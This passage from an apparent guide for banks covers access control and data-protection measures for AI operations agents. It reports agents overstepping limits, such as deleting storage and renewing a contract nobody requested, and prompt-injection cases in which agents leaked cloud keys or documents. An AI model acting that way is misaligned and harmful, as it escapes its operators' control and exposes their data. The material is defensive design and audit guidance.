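The Amazon and PocketOS failures both involved more access than anyone had intended. To avoid this, an organisation has to decide whose identity its agent uses, how the agent gets credentials, what those credentials permit, which actions need approval and how to withdraw access. It helps to make these decisions in that order. For instance, the organisation cannot set rules for what the agent may do if the agent's requests carry only an engineer's name.

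### Whose identity the agent uses

Clinton describes a spectrum of agent identities. At one end, the agent has a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person and is used for a single job. At the other, the agent uses a person's credential while that person is at the keyboard and answers for the result. Accountability is clear at both ends but ambiguous in the middle, where an agent uses someone's identity in systems that the person is not watching.

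Suppose an engineer asks the prod-api agent at 5 p.m. to watch memory use, then goes home. At 3:47 a.m. the agent restarts the application under the engineer's account, and the cloud platform logs a restart by the engineer. The engineer was asleep and hadn't asked for the restart. An auditor can't tell from the log whether the engineer, the agent or someone with a stolen password restarted the application.

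NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, calls credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts. Sharing is especially harmful where a firm needs non-repudiation (proof that stops someone from later denying an action), as with financial transactions and health records. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and linking them to the person or system that operates it.

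When an alert starts the agent, a service account is the simplest choice, and the owner named in the deployment record is accountable for the agent's actions. Delegation is more useful when an engineer makes a request in chat, because the agent's answer should depend on what that engineer is allowed to see.

OAuth, a widely used standard, makes delegation possible without sharing a password. A program that needs limited access to a service receives an access token, often a short signed statement made up of fields called claims. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the token identifies only the engineer, and the receiving system cannot tell that an agent is using it. With delegation, the token carries both identities, as in this example:

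| Claim | What it records | Value |
|---|---|---|
| sub (subject) | On whose behalf | The engineer who asked |
| act (actor) | Who is acting | The prod-api agent |
| aud (audience) | Which system may accept the token | The cloud platform |
| scope | What the token allows | Restart prod-api |
| exp (expiry) | When it stops working | Five minutes after issue |

The bank also has to check what the receiving system does with these fields, because practice varies. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in another claim, "client_id", which identifies the program that requested the token. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) uses "act". According to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), existing specifications do not define a consistent way to represent the parties across different kinds of token. If the cloud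 platform logs only the subject, the audit trail will show only the engineer, even if the bank filled in the other fields correctly. An assessor should therefore ask to see a real log entry.

Tokens can also record a chain of agents, with each earlier actor nested inside the next. But the standard requires the receiving system to base its decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor. If the prod-api agent asks the coding agent for a change, the code repository checks the coding agent's rights, but not whether the prod-api agent should have been able to start a code change. The nested record helps investigators afterwards but does not solve the transitive delegation problem.

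Even the record may be incomplete. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors across several exchanges. Some agents also start sub-agents that use the parent's credentials, so every request seems to come from the parent. The bank can then hold the parent accountable but cannot tell which sub-agent acted.

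### From an alert to a short-lived credential

The quickest way to connect an agent to a service is to give it an API key, a fixed string that grants access to whoever presents it. NIST objects that such keys don't show who is using them, usually grant too much access, and are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. The alternative is to identify the running program and issue it a new credential for each purpose.

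The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) gives each running program, or workload, a unique name within the organisation, such as "payments/prod-api-agent". Before issuing a credential, the SPIFFE service independently checks facts about the program, such as which machine it is on and what the platform that launched it reports, rather than relying on what the program reports about itself. If these facts match the organisation's policy, the service issues a short-lived credential that proves the name and renews it automatically, so nobody has to store a password for the agent.

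OAuth token exchange does the second part. A program presents one token to an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and receives another that suits a particular service and can be much narrower. OpenAI recommends linking the two parts through a task token, which records what the agent is working on and for whom. For the prod-api agent in propose mode, one request could go as follows:

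1. The alert starts the harness in a new container. The SPIFFE service checks the container and issues a credential for the prod-api agent.
2. The authorisation server creates a task token. The token ties this agent to this incident and limits the task to diagnosing prod-api and requesting a restart.
3. The model requests a restart. A credential broker, a trusted program outside the container, presents the task token and asks for a token that works on the cloud platform.
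4. The server compares the request with the task and obtains an engineer's approval. It then issues a token that covers only restarts of prod-api and expires in five minutes.
5. The broker sends the command with the new token. The cloud platform checks the token's issuer, expiry and audience, and confirms that it covers this action on this application. It then restarts prod-api.

The check in step 5 matters because it works even if the harness is faulty. According to Crane, PocketOS lacked this check, so the cloud provider accepted its token for deleting storage even though the token was meant for web domains.

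Short token lifetimes mainly protect against theft. Someone who finds the restart token in a log an hour later cannot use it. A thief who acts within the five minutes still can, unless the bank also adopts a method such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which NIST recommends and which requires the sender to hold a matching secret key. Neither measure does much to stop an agent's mistakes, which can do damage well within five minutes (the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds).

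The checks also cannot establish whether the agent has a good reason to act, because the token is still valid when a planted ticket prompted the restart. The sequence keeps the agent within its task, but the bank needs permissions and approval to deal with bad decisions within that task.

### How far the standards have got

At the end of 2026, most of the standards documents specific to agents were still drafts, so a supplier that says its product follows "the new standards for agent identity" may mean a draft.

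NIST is still gathering views on agent identity and authorisation. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to show how existing identity standards apply to agents. The paper consists mostly of questions, including how to give an agent only the permissions its task requires (least privilege) when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The proposed project covers agents inside an enterprise and excludes external agents from untrusted sources.

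The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). By mid-November, the NCCoE had published a summary of the comments and was taking further feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. A project description was still to come, and the practical guide that NIST wants to produce will come after that.

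The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has moved somewhat further. Its workload identity group discussed the draft by Kasselman and colleagues in July. The minutes record several supporters and one participant who objected that the draft conflated definitions. The group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor, according to the draft's entry in the IETF's records. Adoption means that the group will work on the text, which may still change. In July the group was still finishing the workload credential drafts that this one depends on.

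| Document | Status | Use in an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Approved by the IETF as a Proposed Standard | A bank can require it in a contract |
| SPIFFE | Widely deployed | A bank can require it in a contract |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Working-group draft under a new name | Design advice |
| McGuinness, Prasad and colleagues, Raut | Individual proposals | Evidence of gaps in delegation |
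| Booth and colleagues | Concept paper | Questions to ask a supplier |

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), another individual proposal, sets out how an agent on a hosted platform could obtain tokens from the systems of a customer, such as a bank whose supplier runs the harness. The platform would sign a statement of the agent's identity, and the customer would decide beforehand to trust that platform's signatures. The bank would not need to store its keys with the supplier, but it would depend on the supplier to identify agents correctly.

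A bank can adopt most of Kasselman and colleagues' design now, because they built it almost entirely from existing standards. In its assessment, the bank should describe each control individually instead of claiming compliance with a draft.

### Restart a service, never delete a volume

Once the cloud platform can recognise the agent, the bank has to write rules for what the agent may do. Suppose it should be able to restart prod-api but never delete a storage volume. The bank can express this in three common ways.

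| Method | Rule for this example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The agent belongs to "payment operators", who may restart services | The role may also include deletion, because the people in it sometimes need it |
| Attributes | The agent may restart a service labelled "payments" while that service has an open alert. It may not delete anything labelled "production" | A wrong or missing label changes what the agent can do |
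| Per-action rule | The agent may restart prod-api. The platform refuses everything else | Someone has to update the list whenever the job changes |

Roles are easy to manage but tend to grow as people ask for exceptions. Attribute-based rules can take account of circumstances, which is useful for an agent that works on many services. Booth and colleagues are considering an attribute-based standard for their project. When access depends on attributes, the list of labels becomes part of the security system, so the agent must not be able to edit labels.

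A per-action rule is the safest choice for an agent with one narrow job because it lists what is permitted instead of what is forbidden. The bank can add the condition that an alert must be open, so that a planted ticket alone can't cause a restart. An attacker might still set off an alert by flooding the application.

The assessor should also check what each permission allows, because one permission may cover actions that the bank treats as separate. Kubernetes, the most widely used software for running applications in containers, has no separate permission for restarts. Its standard restart command edits the application's deployment settings, and an account that can edit those settings can also change which software runs. The bank can solve this with a small service that holds the broader permission and accepts only requests to restart prod-api.

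A permitted action can also fall outside the task. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's payment limits, so it could renew the subscription to keep processing invoices. But renewal is a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to sign. Payment limits can't separate new commitments from payments the agent was asked to make, so the bank needs a rule that a person must approve new commitments.

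### Shells, secrets and outbound traffic

Clinton recommends removing dangerous actions from an agent's tool list. A bank that fears the agent will delete a database can remove the delete tool, and Clinton says the agent "will never attempt an action that isn't in its tool list." This holds if every tool is narrow. Clinton adds that an agent with a browser or a command line has more freedom, and could delete the same database through an engineer's browser session or the cloud provider's command-line program.

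Removing a tool from an agent changes only what the harness offers to the model. If the agent can still take the action, the usual reason is that it has a shell, a tool that runs whatever command the model writes. Suppose the bank removes "delete volume" from the prod-api agent's tools but leaves it a shell for reading files. The agent can still delete the volume by running the cloud provider's own program from the shell, provided the shell can access a credential with that permission.

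To prevent the deletion, the bank has to make the storage system deny it for every credential the agent might find. The bank should also remove the shell if the agent can do its job without one. A shorter tool list is still worthwhile because it reduces mistakes, but an assessor should not count it as the control that protects the database.

Giving an agent a shell is less dangerous if its environment contains no credentials. Clinton's rule at Anthropic is that this environment "should never hold a credential worth stealing." In remote sessions of Claude Cowork, the agent sends its request to a proxy without a credential, and the proxy adds the real one before forwarding the request to the service. Kasselman and colleagues likewise require that the model never have access to credentials, because injected text might cause it to reveal them. The February exercise, in which Claude sent an employee's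 cloud keys to an outside address, would have failed if the machine had held no keys.

A broker or proxy that holds an agent's credentials prevents the agent from copying them, but not from using them. If the proxy adds an administrator's credential to every request, the agent has an administrator's powers without ever seeing the password. The proxy therefore has to check each requested action or use a credential that permits very little.

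The bank also has to control where the agent can send data. With an outbound allowlist, all traffic from the agent's environment passes through a proxy that the agent can't reconfigure, and the proxy forwards it only to approved destinations. Clinton calls this the strongest control against prompt injection, since an attacker who has taken over the agent still has to get the data out. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted outbound access can bypass higher-level controls.

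A compromised agent can still send data to an attacker through an approved destination, so Clinton's claim that it has nowhere to send the data is too strong. The reported Cowork attack sent documents to the attacker's account through Anthropic's own interface, which was on the allowlist. The bank should approve particular functions and accounts at each destination, so that the agent can reach the model supplier only with the bank's own account. Even a perfect allowlist would not stop a harmful restart, because the cloud platform has to be on the list.

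### Which actions need approval

OpenAI advises treating production changes, movements of sensitive data, and significant financial or external actions as consequential. For each, the organisation defines an enforced limit, the approval required and a way to recover. The bank might make the following decisions, which cover rollbacks in case it adds them later.

| Action | Enforced limit | Approval | Recovery |
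|---|---|---|---|
| Query telemetry | Filtered fields, capped searches | None | None for data already disclosed |
| Restart prod-api | Two an hour | One engineer | Engineers start it by hand |
| Roll back a release | Previous release only | One engineer and the service owner | Reinstall the newer release |
| Delete a volume or change network settings | The agent's account cannot do it | None available | Not applicable |

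The last row has no approval step because these actions should never happen, and an approval step would create a chance that someone approves one.

For the other changes, the approver should see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, as OpenAI recommends, and not just the name of a familiar service. An engineer can assess "Restart prod-api in production, interrupting payments in progress" but learns almost nothing from "Use the cloud connector". The screen should also show the exact command, how to reverse the action, what would happen if the engineer waited, and the evidence from systems the agent cannot edit.

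The approval must also cover only that command. Otherwise the agent could get approval to restart prod-api and then restart something else. Approvals could prevent this by working like transaction tokens, which Kasselman and colleagues recommend for passing requests between a system's internal services. Each token is valid for a single transaction and does not work if anyone changes the details.

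A click on "Allow" in the agent's own window is weak evidence of approval, because the harness draws the button and reports the answer. A faulty or compromised harness could report a click that never happened. Kasselman and colleagues therefore do not accept local confirmation alone as authorisation. They want the authorisation server to send the person a confirmation request directly, for example as a phone notification, and to issue the token only if the person accepts.

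They concede that the existing protocol for such notifications does not suit mid-task confirmations very well. This is an obstacle for operations agents, which usually need approval between diagnosis and repair. The bank can avoid part of the problem by treating each repair as a new request with its own token.

### A tired engineer as the second person

In OAuth, the person who confirms a request is normally the user the agent is acting for. Their confirmation is consent, but it does not satisfy segregation of duties. If an engineer asks the agent for a restart and then approves the agent's proposal, the same person has requested and approved the change.

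When a person starts the task, the authorisation server can enforce the rule by comparing the token's subject with the approver and refusing the approval if they match. When an alert starts the task, no person made the request, so the server should instead refuse approval from whoever configured the agent or wrote its instructions, since that person shaped the proposal.

A second agent is a poor substitute for a human approver because both agents may well make the same mistake if they read the same log line planted by an attacker. OpenAI accepts review models that advise and can recommend escalation, but says they should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

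Even with two separate people, the rule achieves little if the approver doesn't read the request. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they learn to click "allow" just to keep work moving. It compares this to MFA (multi-factor authentication) bombing, in which an attacker floods someone with login notifications until they accept one.

The comparison with MFA bombing is plausible, but it isn't based on measurements of engineers approving agents' repairs. A victim of MFA bombing should refuse every request, while an engineer should accept most requests from a good agent. The engineer may be more likely to approve a harmful request, because hundreds of correct proposals make careful reading feel like a waste of time. NIST gives no rate at which people approve harmful proposals, so an assessor can't cite it for a figure such as "approval stops 95% of errors".

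The organisation's records offer some evidence of whether engineers check the agent's proposals before approving them. If engineers approved all 300 of last month's proposals, the agent may have been right every time. But if the typical approval took four seconds, nobody was checking, and the assessment should give the approval step little or no credit.

The most useful remedy is for the agent to request approval less often. Suppose it makes 40 requests in a night and a proper check of each takes three minutes, for a total of two hours. If 36 of the requests are for harmless diagnostic commands, the bank can permit those commands in advance and cut the checking to 12 minutes. In Samaddar's server incident, a harmless command also needed approval and waited 32 minutes for it.

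NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions beforehand. This reduces interruptions, but if the plan is based on a wrong diagnosis, a careless reviewer can approve several harmful steps at once. A plan for prod-api should name each command and target, expire at the end of the incident and require new approval for any change.

Agents can also put credentials at risk by asking people for them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a way to request more input during a task. An agent whose command is refused could use it to ask the engineer for a password, and at 3:47 a.m. the engineer might type one in. The protocol warns against requesting sensitive information this way. The bank should block such requests in the harness and tell its engineers that the agent never needs their credentials.

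### Stopping the task and cancelling its tokens

Suppose an engineer notices that the prod-api agent is following a false diagnosis and stops it. The restart token that the authorisation server issued is valid for another four minutes, and another program that holds it can still use it. If the engineer revokes the token instead, a restart already in progress will continue. OpenAI therefore treats stopping execution and revoking authority as separate operations, and responders need to be able to do both.

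Jones and colleagues explain that a token exchange happens once and creates no close link between the old token and the new one. Cancelling the task token therefore does not automatically cancel the restart token that the broker obtained with it. A system can pass the cancellation on, but the bank has to build or buy that feature.

How quickly a cancellation takes effect also depends on how the cloud platform checks tokens. A platform that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a cancelled token until it expires. The platform can detect the cancellation if it queries the authorisation server, but each check then depends on that server being available. Kasselman and colleagues describe a third option, in which the server notifies other systems of a cancellation and they discard any saved decisions.

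If a platform checks only a token's signature and expiry, the agent can keep its access after the bank stops issuing tokens, until the last one expires. With five-minute tokens, that takes up to five minutes. The bank should also look for refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens without repeating the initial authorisation, because an overlooked one can extend access for much longer.

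Responders need narrow controls as well as a complete shutdown. Claude Cowork has a single switch that disables connectors for every user, including in active sessions, but administrators can also remove access from one group or disable only a connector's write operations. Clinton advises planning all three before an incident. For prod-api, the bank could withdraw the agent's restart permission but let it keep reading telemetry, so that it can still help engineers with the diagnosis. If the bank suspects that the agent is leaking data, it has to withdraw read access too.

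Finally, the responders have to find work that the agent has already delegated. If the prod-api agent asked the coding agent for a fix at 3:49, the coding agent can keep writing it under its own identity. By morning, every token from the incident will have expired, but the code change may still be in the review queue, and the next engineer may approve it.

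## Where the agent's data goes and where it may go

Revoking an agent's access tokens stops it from reading more data, but does not erase the data it has already read. Each log line in the agent's prompt can leave copies with the model supplier, in the chat channel and in the bank's records. An assessor has to find those copies before judging whether the law allows them.

Suppose the imaginary bank is in Germany and rents both the model and the harness from an American supplier. At 3:46 a.m. a payment fails, and prod-api logs "payment declined, customer 48213377, attempt 3". A minute later the memory alert starts the agent, which reads this line along with several hundred others.

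### Following one log line

A model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the harness usually resends the whole investigation each time. If a line containing a customer number first appears in the third of twenty requests, the supplier receives that number 18 times. Some services store the conversation instead, so the supplier keeps one lasting copy and the harness doesn't have to resend it. OpenAI keeps such conversations until the organisation using the service deletes them. By default, it also keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days.

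The agent's own output creates more copies of the line. The agent may quote it in the incident channel, where the coding agent reads it and sends it to its own model. The first agent may also save the line in its incident notes and reread it months later, which starts the sequence again.

The agent's telemetry is easy to overlook. According to Clinton, Claude Cowork includes prompt content by default in the activity stream it sends to a customer's security logs, while Claude Code leaves it out unless the customer opts in. The Cowork stream also includes the parameters of each tool call, so if the agent searched the logs for "48213377", the stream would include that number. The bank needs much of this data for its audit trail, so it can't simply switch the stream off.

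Finally, an engineer who reports a fault to the supplier may attach the agent's transcript, and a support worker in another country may open it. The table below lists all these copies of the line, with invented entries for the bank.

| Copy | Holder | Where the holder stores, processes or reads it | Lifetime | What the bank has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original log line | Bank | Frankfurt | 90 days | Whether prod-api needs to log the number at all |
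| Harness session | Supplier (US) | EU | Until someone deletes it | Who deletes sessions, and when |
| Model request and cache | Supplier (US) | Any EU country | Up to 24 hours | Which countries the contract lists |
| Abuse-monitoring log | Supplier (US) | Unknown | Up to 30 days | Whether the supplier will leave prompts out |
| Incident notes | Bank | Frankfurt | No limit | An expiry date and a filter on what the agent saves |
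| Incident channel | Chat supplier (US) | Ireland; 40 staff and the coding agent read it | Two years | Whether the agent may quote log lines |
| Coding agent's prompt | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A table like this one for the coding agent |
| Agent's telemetry | Bank | Frankfurt | One year | Whether to record prompts and tool parameters |
| Support ticket | Supplier (US) | Support staff in India | Unknown | Whether engineers may attach transcripts |

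The bank can check its own rows with a made-up customer number. An engineer plants the number in a test log line, runs an investigation and then searches for it in every store the bank controls. For the supplier's rows, the bank must rely on the contract, the supplier's documents and any right to audit.

### Residency, localisation and sovereignty

Data residency is where an organisation or its supplier keeps data, usually determined by a setting or a contract term. Localisation is a legal duty to keep data in a particular country. Sovereignty concerns whose law can force someone to hand the data over. A supplier's page headed "data residency" normally covers only residency.

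If the bank sends its prompts through OpenAI's European address and uses a supported model and service, OpenAI stores and processes the content in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) or Switzerland. That satisfies a residency requirement. But OpenAI is an American company, and under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can demand data that a cloud provider under US jurisdiction controls, wherever the servers are. If the bank had promised that its data would be subject only to European law, this deployment would break that promise.

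The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national data regulators agree common positions, warns that a supplier working inside Europe may still be subject to another country's law. A contract can't remove this problem. The EDPB says that a clause allowing disclosure under a government order does not release the supplier from its duties under EU law. Under that law, an order from a foreign court or authority has force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A supplier that receives an American order without such a basis could therefore have to break either American or EU law.

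Deleting data quickly helps more, because a supplier cannot hand over a prompt it no longer has. Encryption with keys that only the bank holds protects stored copies in a similar way. Neither fully protects the prompt while the model processes it, because the model needs readable text. Only a supplier outside American jurisdiction, or the bank's own hardware, avoids American law altogether. Most banks will probably accept the residual risk, since European law does not ban American suppliers, but a defence ministry might not accept it.

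### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Here the bank is the controller and the model supplier is a processor. Their contract must limit the supplier to the bank's documented instructions, including on transfers abroad. It must also require the supplier to delete or return the data when the service ends, and to allow audits. The supplier needs the bank's authorisation before it brings in another processor. If the company that sells the harness rents its model from someone else, the model's developer should appear on the list of sub-processors.

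Controllers must also ensure that, by default, they process only the personal data each purpose requires. Sending raw logs to an agent is hard to reconcile with this duty. Diagnosing a memory fault rarely requires knowing which customer's payment failed, so the bank needs a reason for every identifier it leaves in the logs.

The GDPR requires the controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In it, the controller describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks and sets out measures against them. Large-scale use of health data specifically requires an assessment, so a hospital whose logs contain patient details will almost certainly need one. A bank has to judge whether its risk is high enough to require one. The controller must review the assessment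 when the risk changes, for instance when a new model comes with longer data retention.

The GDPR allows personal data to leave Europe if the European Commission has declared the destination country's protection adequate, or if safeguards such as the Commission's standard contract clauses are in place. Other transfers are allowed only under narrow exceptions. The same conditions apply when the recipient passes the data on to another country. Regulators generally treat remote access from outside Europe as a transfer, so the table includes a row for the support worker in India. Individual EU countries may set stricter limits for particular kinds of data. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), a marked-up copy of the law, shows amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, so an assessor should check the wording in force.

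The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) also requires financial firms' contracts for information technology services to name the regions or countries where the supplier and its subcontractors provide the service and process and store data. The supplier must give notice before changing those locations. The locations need not be in Europe, so a contract that names Virginia can satisfy this clause, but one that promises "secure global infrastructure" does not. If the service supports a critical function and the supplier is based outside the EU, the firm must also consider whether the law there is effectively enforced.

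India's rule for payment data is much stricter. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India ordered payment firms to store full transaction data only in India, with an exception for the foreign part of a cross-border payment. Later guidance let firms process payments abroad if they deleted the foreign copy and brought the data back within one business day or 24 hours, whichever came first. A supplier's 30-day abuse log in another country would break that limit for any data the rule covers. In Germany the same log would raise questions about contracts and safeguards, but its location alone would not make it unlawful.

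### What the providers offer

Regional services differ in what stays in the region. The entries below come from the providers' own documents as of late 2026.

| Provider | Where the customer can keep processing | Where the provider keeps stored copies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The US, Europe or the United Arab Emirates | The chosen region. Seven more countries offer storage without local processing |
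| Anthropic, bought directly | The US only | The US |
| Amazon Bedrock | A wider area such as the EU | The region the request came from, but any abuse-detection copy stays in the region that processed it |
| Microsoft, "DataZone" service | Any EU member state, for a customer whose resource is in the EU | The area the customer chose, including abuse-monitoring data |

India is one of OpenAI's storage-only countries. OpenAI may process content elsewhere and keep it there temporarily, so a payment firm under the Reserve Bank's rule would need to know for how long. OpenAI's regional commitments don't cover support requests, billing details or usage statistics in any country.

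Anthropic's *Data residency* lists only two options for where data is processed, "us" and "global", so the German bank would have to use Claude through a cloud platform to keep processing in Europe. The choice of platform changes the bank's legal position. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Amazon is the processor for Claude on Bedrock, but Anthropic remains the processor for Claude on Microsoft's platform.

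Cloud platforms often route requests between data centres to find spare capacity. AWS's geographic setting for the EU keeps requests inside the EU, although prompts may leave the region they started in, according to *Geographic cross-Region inference*. This suits the GDPR but not a rule that requires data to stay in one country. AWS also offers a global setting, priced about 10% lower. AWS can add regions to the global setting but never changes the list for a geographic one, according to its *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*. A bank subject to DORA should choose a geographic setting, because it can copy the fixed list of regions into its contract.

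A regional setting restricts where the model runs. Anthropic points out that it does not affect where the company stores data or where connected services such as Slack process data.

Zero data retention is an arrangement in which the provider stores no prompts or responses once it has answered. It would shorten several rows of the bank's table, but it has important exceptions:

- **Models.** Anthropic requires 30-day retention for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and their successors, including Fable 5.2, unless it expressly authorises otherwise. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular models for particular customers, after written notice.
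- **Features.** Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them, and its connector for outside tools is not eligible either. The interface does not block ineligible features, so an engineer could turn one on and leave the arrangement without seeing an error.
- **Flagged content.** Anthropic may keep prompts and responses for up to two years if its safety systems flag them. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers| in every case.

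Flagging matters especially for operations agents because the logs they read record attacks. A classifier could flag a prompt full of real exploit attempts as misuse, and the supplier would then keep the customer numbers beside those attempts for much longer than the bank expected.

Providers have a reason to want the data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, such as when an agent carries on after someone tells it to stop. OpenAI's answer is to run automated checks on content that stays in storage the customer controls, and to receive only the type and severity of any alert. A bank that adopts this keeps its prompts away from OpenAI's staff but has to protect another copy of them itself.

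Regional processing does not reduce diagnostic quality when the same model is available in the region. The bank pays about 10% more for recent OpenAI models, and it may wait longer for answers because OpenAI does not offer the fast mode of GPT-6 Astra with European residency. Quality falls only when the rules exclude the best model. For example, a bank that insists on zero retention would normally have to choose a Claude model below the Fable and Mythos range.

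### Taking the customer out of the log line

The bank can avoid many of these questions by removing the customer number before the supplier receives it. It should either filter the number out in its own telemetry tool or stop prod-api from logging it. A filter inside the harness would act too late, because the supplier runs the harness and would already have received the raw log line.

Redaction replaces every identifier with the same word, such as "removed", so the agent can't tell whether fifty failed payments came from one customer or from fifty. Failures from one customer suggest a broken account or an attacker, while failures from fifty suggest a fault in the service. A crude filter that deletes every eight-digit number may also delete the request numbers that let the agent follow a payment from service to service. It will still miss a name that a customer typed into a free-text field.

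A stable pseudonym replaces a customer number with the same label each time it appears, such as "customer-7F3A", so the agent can still count and compare. The bank should calculate the label with a secret key. Without one, the supplier could run all 100 million possible eight-digit numbers through the same formula and find the match in seconds or minutes. The bank's software can restore the real number on the engineer's screen.

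Pseudonyms still hide any useful information in the customer number. Suppose payments fail only for customers whose numbers begin with 48, because the bank has just moved them to a new database. The agent would miss the pattern unless the bank added a label such as "database group 2". Generating pseudonyms with a new key for each incident prevents the supplier from following a customer over several months, but it also prevents the agent from noticing that the same account failed in an earlier incident.

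The nearest measurement of how hiding data affects diagnosis comes from Pasquini and colleagues, whose shield used similar labels and barely affected their agent's success on genuine faults. Little can be inferred from that small test about cases like the database example, where the hidden text matters to the diagnosis. For memory faults like prod-api's, stable pseudonyms are probably the best default. The GDPR still applies to the data because the bank can reverse the pseudonyms, so the bank should keep the supplier's contract and transfer safeguards in place.

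### Running the model in-house

If the bank runs the model on its own hardware, the log line never reaches a model supplier. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that privacy rules force organisations to do this and to use small models. European law does not require self-hosting, but a strict localisation rule or a sovereignty requirement can. Budget also limits model size. Yang and colleagues estimate that a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 215 gigabytes of memory, which they consider too expensive for most enterprises. Three large data-centre graphics cards can hold that much, so a big bank could probably afford it.

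Their system, Autonomous Operations Intelligence, divides the work among four components:

- The Observer plans the investigation but cannot run commands.
- The Probe runs commands that only read.
- The Executor makes changes, using only commands that match 47 permitted patterns, and logs each one.
- The Compressor shortens the raw output, and the Observer sees only the shortened version.

This division applies least privilege but does not provide segregation of duties in an auditor's sense. The Observer decides both what to investigate and when to make a repair, and no second person has to agree. The Compressor does not protect privacy either, because it is designed to remove repetition rather than names.

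The researchers tested the system on AIOpsLab, a benchmark of 86 tasks on live test clusters. GPT-4o mini solved 14.7% of the tasks in a simple harness and 58.1% in the new one. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters that can run locally, solved 66.3%, but that figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Its average attempt succeeded 38.6% of the time, compared with 57.0% for a single attempt by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the simple harness. The average is more relevant in a real incident, when operators don't know which of five diagnoses is right.

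Yang and colleagues then trained the Observer on 23 tasks. At each step the model proposed four possible next moves, and another model scored them. Training made a move more likely or less likely according to how it compared with the rest of its group:

*advantage = (score of the move − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores*

The table shows success rates on the other 63 tasks.

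| Task | Number of tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-14B, untrained | Qwen3-14B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a fault | 22 | 54.5% | 65.5% | 90.9% |
| Locate the faulty component | 22 | 40.9% | 22.7% | 18.2% |
| Find the root cause | 12 | 8.3% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Repair the fault | 7 | 57.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| All | 63 | 41.3% | 33.7% | 42.9% |

In the last row, the small local model solved 27 test tasks and Sonnet solved 26. The paper presents this as a small local model surpassing a frontier model, but the lead comes from how the researchers chose the test tasks. Sonnet had solved 49 of the 86 tasks, and the researchers took all 23 training tasks from those 49. The test set therefore contained every task Sonnet had failed but only about half of those it had solved.

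Judging by their names, two of the 22 detection tasks contain no fault. An agent that reported a fault every time would score 20 out of 22, or 90.9%, the same as the trained model. The matching score doesn't prove that the model did this, but a bank should test any local agent on plenty of healthy systems.

The local model, Qwen3-14B, did much worse than Sonnet at locating and repairing faults, which is most of what the bank wants from its agent. The gap may be larger than the scores show, because Sonnet ran in the weaker harness, and Anthropic now lists it as deprecated. Newer and larger open models should do better than Qwen3-14B, but the study did not test any.

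Training can also undo the privacy benefit. Yang and colleagues used Sonnet's investigations as training examples and suggest that an organisation could use its own incident records, which contain customer data. If the bank used a hosted model to score the training steps, it would send out the same data it bought the hardware to keep in-house.

On this evidence, a small in-house model suits read mode, where it can raise an alarm and collect evidence for an engineer. The bank could also use a local model to read the raw logs and give a hosted model only a pseudonymised summary. In either case, the bank would still have to deal with the data in the incident channel, the saved notes and the agent's telemetry, because running the model in-house removes only the copies the model's supplier would hold.

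## What auditors and regulators ask to see

The agent's telemetry is the bank's main evidence of what the agent did, but it contains data the bank would often prefer not to keep. An auditor may ask for it a year after an incident, and a banking supervisor may want some of it the same day.

### What an auditor tests

An auditor wants to know whether a control exists, whether it worked throughout the period under review, and what evidence proves it. For example, the imaginary bank requires an independent engineer to approve each restart of prod-api. A written policy shows only that somebody intended this. To check that the control exists, the auditor reads the settings of the authorisation server, which issues the agent's tokens, and watches it reject an unapproved restart.

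That check covers a single day. For the rest of the year, the auditor picks past restarts and looks for the approval for each one. The list of restarts should come from the cloud platform, because the harness's own list would omit any restart that bypassed the harness.

If a share *p* of restarts has no approval, the chance that a random sample of *n* restarts contains none of them is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

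If 5% of restarts lack an approval, a sample of 25 will include none of them about 28% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 5% of the time. The bank's approvals are machine-readable, so instead of sampling, it can run a program each night that matches every restart to its approval and reports any restart without one.

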